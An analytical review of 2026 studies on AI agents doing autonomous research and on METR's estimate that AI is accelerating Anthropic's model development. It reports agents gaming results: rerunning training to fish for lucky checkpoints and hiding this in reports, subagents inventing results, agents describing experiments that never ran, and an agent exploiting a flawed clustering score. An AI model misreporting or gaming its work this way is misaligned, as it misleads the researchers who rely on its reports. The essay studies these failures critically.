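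Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. This benefits from luck in the same way as picking the best of several ideas, which may have inflated ScientistTwo's results. Even if a method does nothing, when its scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing. Sol's final report didn't mention them.

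Epoch then tested GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. It got the highest score of any model with a partial version of SDPO, but its report didn't credit the method. Fable 5.1, which also seemed familiar with the paper, tried to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments failed. In a separate run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's full text. None of the three models matched the original result.

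Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks for agents. In the shadow evaluation, however, the engineering went smoothly. The two findings are compatible if getting an experiment to run is different from getting a new training method to work, which can depend on many small choices that a paper doesn't mention. People often struggle to rebuild a method from a paper too, so we would need to know how a human team does with the same text and the same 3,000 GPU-hours before calling this a weakness specific to agents.

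SDPO is also a hard standard to match because Epoch chose it knowing that it worked. Many research teams try to improve training and find nothing as good, and their failures don't become benchmarks. An agent that does worse than SDPO in one attempt might still do as well as a typical team. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues, who left the model out of their own main test.

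### Do agents make the same decisions as people?

Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, used a much larger sample. They took 152 papers that ICLR had selected for oral presentation in 2026, an honour for a small share of accepted papers, and set an agent three tasks for each:

- **Idea:** propose a research idea from the paper's references and a broad topic, such as "Agent Safety".
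- **Experiments:** plan experiments to test the human researchers' idea.
- **Writing:** write the paper from the human researchers' idea, plan and results.

The study counts these 3 × 152 tasks as 456 "research trajectories", but none is a complete project, and the agent ran no experiments. Each task started from material produced by humans so that a poor idea couldn't make the plan or the paper worse.

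A language model turned the human version into a checklist of questions, and people removed or rewrote the vague ones. Another model then checked the agent's version against the list, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. The weighted average of these marks is the AutoHRS (AutoResearcher–Human Research Similarity) score.

The agent's ideas scored 0.15 on average. The best idea for each paper scored 0.29, but Si and colleagues picked it afterwards with the same checklist they used for scoring, which favours lucky guesses. The agent often found the general problem but rarely the human solution. Even its best ideas fully matched only 42% of the checklist items about the research problem and 12% of those about the method.

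For the experiment plans, the scores were as follows:

| Part of the plan | Weight | Average score | Items fully matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.10 | 0.52 | 42% |
| Set-up (datasets, models) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 22% |
| Baselines and comparisons | 0.30 | 0.36 | 29% |
| Evaluation (metrics, repeated runs) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 26% |
| Ablations and analysis | 0.15 | 0.38 | 30% |
| **Overall** | | **0.36** | |

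The agent usually identified what an experiment was meant to show but chose a different way to show it than the human researchers did. It tended to use popular models and standard metrics, while the researchers more often designed a metric for the question. The agent scored 0.65 on writing. This doesn't prove that agents are better at writing than at planning, because the writing task gave the agent much more of the human work to start from.

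An agent's plan that differs from the human one is only sometimes a failure. If the human paper compares its method with the best recent one and the agent's plan doesn't, the plan is probably worse, and Zhang and colleagues found the same fault in the Cornell papers. But a different dataset may be just as good, and the checklist gives no credit for it. Si and colleagues present similarity as a stand-in for quality, yet they conclude that future systems should make decisions more like human researchers do. Their results don't support that conclusion, because they never tested whether the plans closer to the human ones were better.

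The agent's score of 0.36 is hard to interpret because there is no score for human experts on the same task. Two experts who received the same idea would plan different experiments. If their plans typically scored 0.4 against each other, the agent's plans would be nearly as close as experts usually get. If they scored 0.8, the agent would be far behind. To find out, researchers would have to ask a few experts to do the agent's tasks for some of the papers. The ideas are especially hard to match, since ICLR probably chose some of these papers for oral presentation because nobody would have guessed their ideas from the references.

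Other tests suggest that similarity to human ideas is neither enough for good research nor necessary. In the shadow evaluation, the agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but their papers still scored 1 and 2. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave some agents human ideas to start from, but this didn't improve their results.

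The main AutoHRS test also used a fairly old agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Si and colleagues chose because its training ended before the papers appeared. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored similarly on part of the test, but all three are well behind the newest models.

The evidence for the scoring method, AutoHRS, is also limited. On 20 examples, its scores correlated more closely with human judgements (0.64 to 0.70) than a single AI judge's did (0.50 to 0.64). But the researchers chose the weights in the formula to maximise agreement with human judgements, apparently the same ones, so part of that advantage may come from the tuning.

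### Are newer models more honest about their results?

The shadow evaluation is encouraging on this point. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its subagents, caught all five before they reached the final draft. The agents also dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted and wrote code to reproduce every result.

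However, two clean papers don't prove that the newer model is more reliable. In the Cornell study, 11 of Claude Code's 39 papers had no mismatch with their files, and a model with that same rate would produce two clean papers in a row about 8% of the time ((11/39)²).

The InnovationEval reports were misleading in a different way from the Cornell papers. The agents had run the experiments, and Owen and Bye say the reports weren't directly untrue, but they left out that the gains came from reruns, or that the method was old or had little effect. Checking such a report's numbers against the result files, as the Cornell reviewers did, might reveal no mismatch. A reviewer would have to look at all the runs, including those the report doesn't mention.

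GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both tests. It honestly reported a negative result in the shadow evaluation but hid its reruns in InnovationEval, so honesty seems to depend on the task as well as the model. One possible reason is that InnovationEval gave it a score to beat, which it could raise by luck, while the shadow evaluation required a paper and had no single score.

Agents appear to have done much worse in a third test. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) reports on "Into the Unknown", in which nine agents worked on open questions from US national laboratories. None of their 135 papers met all the experts' requirements, and 114 (84%) failed an integrity check. Several agents described experiments that had never happened. GPT-6 Astra did best but also fell short. These figures need some caution because the article is an AI-written summary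 of a news story, and no human read it before publication. The 84% is comparable with the 62% of Cornell papers that contradicted their files only if the two checks counted the same faults.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, 32 times in total. The agents reliably checked results when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas.

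### Where agents already beat people

When the problem is fixed and success is easy to measure, agents can do better than experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues asked agents to train a language model out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, with public benchmarks to measure success. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that scored 1 and 2 out of 6 in the shadow evaluation, so the model alone can't explain those low scores. The type of task probably matters a great deal. The agents also faced weaker human competition, because the 28 researchers had at most eight hours each, while the researchers who wrote the NeurIPS papers had months.

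*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested experiment design, the skill that Zhang and colleagues found most lacking. On eight unpublished AI research tasks, a model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every attempt, ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts did the same job as the model, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 beat this standard, and Sherburn estimates that it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, so it could reach the experts' score with less than half as much. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is probably real but could be small.

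Opus 5.5 is newer than any of the models in the main shadow evaluation or InnovationEval runs, and it might do better on those tests too. But TasteVal supplies the problem and scores each attempt, so the agent can always check its progress. The TabPFN agent had to decide for itself when an idea had failed and what would count as a good answer.

Choosing the question seems even harder. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

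## Can AI speed up research before it can do all of it alone?

AI can speed up research before it can do all of it alone, and it probably already does, especially where a computer or an expert can check the result. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an AI can produce a good paper unaided. Their study wasn't designed to measure whether AI gets a research team to its results sooner, which is a separate question, though the word "auto-research" conflates the two.

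AI may speed up research before it can do all of it alone, by doing part of a project faster and leaving the rest to people. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent on code and experiments and 40 on choosing the question and interpreting the results. If agents do the first part ten times as fast and people still have to do the second, the project takes 46 days (60/10 + 40), which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the code and experiments took no time, the other 40 days would limit the speed-up to 2.5 times.

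### Karpathy's loop

Andrej Karpathy's Auto-Research starts from a short program that trains a small language model. An agent edits the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improved and otherwise restores the previous version. The guide *karpathy/autoresearch* gives a pace of about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

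The score, called bits per byte, measures how well the model predicts text that it hasn't trained on:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p

Here B is the length of the text in bytes, and p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If every piece were one byte long and the model always gave the right one a probability of 1/2, the score would be 1. With a probability of 1/4, the score would be 2, so lower is better.

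This arrangement removes much of what went wrong in the Cornell study. A person has already chosen the question. A separate program that the agent may not edit calculates the score, so the agent can't simply write a number into a table, as Kimi Code did in "DU-VPT". A planned change that never runs gets no score. Every change also has to beat the best version so far, which serves as a baseline but may be weaker than the best published method.

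Picking the best of many runs still favors lucky runs, as it did in InnovationEval. If an agent tries 100 useless changes, the best of them will on average look about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical run. A change that helps a small model after five minutes of training may also do nothing for a large one.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the loop in commercial use. It describes more than 220 experiments on two systems for Amazon's book recommendations. The first system represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, placing books bought by the same customers close together. Its score is how often the six books nearest to a customer's purchase include the next book that customer bought. Engineers had already worked for four weeks on a version that scored 3.79%.

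| Set-up | Best score | Compared with the engineers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' version | 3.79% | 1.00× |
| One agent, changing only settings and model design | 3.73% | 0.98× |
| One agent, rewriting the whole training program | 4.17% | 1.10× |
| With a second agent that repairs the code before it runs | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| With a third agent that suggests a new direction when progress stalls | 6.90% | 1.82× |

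Later set-ups built on earlier discoveries, so the table can't show exactly how much each agent contributed. The third agent's most useful suggestion was to describe each book by the other books people buy with it, and by the books people buy with those. Over the next three experiments, the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98%, about a third of the total gain in the last row.

The 6.90% also comes from the best of 11 test dates. The average over all 11 was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the engineers' score. That is still a large improvement, though Chandran and colleagues had not yet shown that it led customers to buy more books.

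The main agent ran on Sonnet 4.6, and the two supporting agents ran on Opus 4.6, a more expensive model from the same company and the one Claude Code used in the Cornell study. Opus 4.6's papers in that study often contradicted their own files, yet the model could still contribute to a real improvement when it had a fixed target and no control over the score.

One agent also solved a problem it hadn't been given. The engineers' version covered only the 17% of books with a record of joint purchases. While testing something else, the agent noticed the gap and wrote a method that places the remaining books by their text. It could notice the gap only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

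### When the score is wrong

Amazon's second system sorts books into broad groups, then into narrower groups within them. Its score is a weighted average of how similar the books in a group are at three levels:

score = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1 is the similarity within the broadest groups and L3 within the narrowest. The agents raised the score from 0.348 to 0.735, but they also found a shortcut. Books in smaller groups are more similar to each other, so creating more groups raises the score. Many of the narrowest groups ended up with a single book, which doesn't help someone looking for similar books.

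People then limited the number of levels and added two more criteria, for genre mix and group size. None of the 15 runs met all three criteria at once. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the criteria conflict and designed a fix outside the model. The agent had never questioned the score and could not change it. A fixed score makes it much harder to invent a result, but someone still has to check that the score measures the right thing.

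Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight weeks of an engineer's time, which is probably too high. The estimate counts the time people would have needed to run all the experiments, including wasted runs and repeated tests, many of which engineers would have skipped. In the second system, only about 65% of the experiments were productive, and the agent tried one training length at least six times despite instructions not to. The estimate also doesn't subtract the time people spent building the scaffold and rewriting the instructions between runs.

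The agents worked on the first system for about ten weeks, so the loop more clearly saved people's effort than calendar time. People also set the goals and made the main changes of direction in the second system, which puts it at about L2 on the *AutoResearch AI* scale.

### A result that experts can check

Mathematics has no score to raise gradually, but an expert can check a finished proof without knowing how anyone found it. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points placed one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the right spacing does somewhat better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

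An internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026. For some exponent above 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more pairs than the conjecture allows. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

A mathematician can judge a proof from what is on the page, without comparing logs with the text or asking whether an experiment was big enough. Experts seldom disagree for long about whether a proof works, while two conference committees may disagree about whether a paper deserves acceptance.

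Getting this result was still a different task from the one the Cornell agents had, because Erdős had posed the question and 80 years of failed attempts had shown that it was hard.

### Is AI speeding up the work of AI companies?

The best evidence on this question comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

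METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates:

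| Basis of the estimate | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised in benchmarks than its competitors'.

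Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If so, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Much like SAR, readers can follow the argument but can't open the files. METR saw the evidence, which makes the estimate more trustworthy than a company's own claim, but its access was also restricted.

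Adding the recent internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress across the public models alone could look steady except for a single jump with Claude Mythos.

### What a doubling would mean for researchers

If AI has really doubled the pace of progress, it must be helping the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough calculation. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

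Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three to double the total from two to four. Cotra allows for uncertainty and assumes that methods are improving two to three times as fast as before.

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

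speed of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when progress speeds up, so Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

The assumption that labour and computing power count equally makes a large difference. If computing power counted for twice as much as labour, the same speed-up would require 8 to 27 times as much labour. The staff's figure is weak support, because people can easily misjudge how much faster a tool makes them.

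If the tenfold figure is right, AI must be helping with nearly everything the researchers do. In the 100-day example, AI left 40 days of work untouched, which capped the speed-up at 2.5 times. For a tenfold speed-up, it could leave at most ten days untouched. So AI would be helping with much of the planning and interpretation that the Cornell agents did badly, although people at Anthropic can correct its mistakes.

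METR's measure can't confirm this directly, because it tracks how fast models improve on tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows how far that improvement extends to open-ended work. Owen and Bye say AI can already optimize a defined metric, as in Karpathy's loop, but no agent in their InnovationEval test matched the human invention.

### Expected or observed?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

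- The company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI's automation of the research is a plausible cause.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it might soon meet this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

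An expectation is enough under the policy, so the statement doesn't independently confirm that AI has already doubled Anthropic's progress. Cotra, writing four days earlier, thought METR's findings already put the company over the threshold. Whether progress has already doubled is a close call. METR's central estimate is about 2 for all causes together and about 1.7 for AI alone, so the answer depends partly on which figure has to reach 2.

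METR also reviewed an earlier generation of Anthropic's models, those of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### What forecasters would make of the Cornell result

The AI Futures Project, known for a scenario of very fast progress called "AI 2027", shortened its forecasts on 10 November because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. By then, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even the member who expected this soonest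 gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Replacing every human researcher means replacing the people who choose the questions and decide whether the evidence is good enough. Zhang and colleagues found agents weak at designing convincing experiments. The forecasters would probably regard the Cornell papers as out of date, and reasonably so, because three older agents with a light scaffold are very different from a company's research operation. But METR's index doesn't measure whether agents have improved at designing experiments. A forecast for 2027 has to assume that agents' skills in choosing questions, designing experiments and judging evidence will improve about as quickly as benchmark scores, or that a company can do without them.

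Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims. One is that AI will soon do all AI research, which Davidson now thinks is considerably more likely than before. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating by itself until it reaches superintelligence. That requires each improvement in AI to produce enough additional research to cause the next one, even without more computing power. Anthropic's doubling suggests that a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't stopped the acceleration so far, but Davidson still considers it plausible that it will later.

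Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November, expects a longer wait. Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that runaway progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The Cornell result fits this view, since agents that need people to check their numbers and strengthen their experiments could remain useful assistants for years. But we can't infer from it whether full automation is two years away or 14.

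Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Fei and colleagues divide their 100 research tasks along similar lines, into improvement towards a set target and open-ended discovery. The Erdős disproof is an example of a task with a checkable answer, while the Cornell papers are examples of open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues take AI's potential to transform society seriously, but they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. From that point of view, producing many papers that somebody has to check against their files wouldn't speed up science much until researchers found a faster way to check them.

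There is strong evidence that AI does worse at open-ended research than at checkable tasks, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Scores on checkable tasks have risen quickly and can be compared across models. To show that open-ended research is falling further behind, we would need similar measurements for several generations of models, and the Cornell study provides only one. Running newer models on its 13 topics, with the same reviewers and file inspection, would give a second. If the new papers were reliable and ambitious, the AI Futures Project's forecast would look more plausible. If benchmark scores had risen sharply but the papers were still small or unreliable, that would favour Kapoor and colleagues' view.
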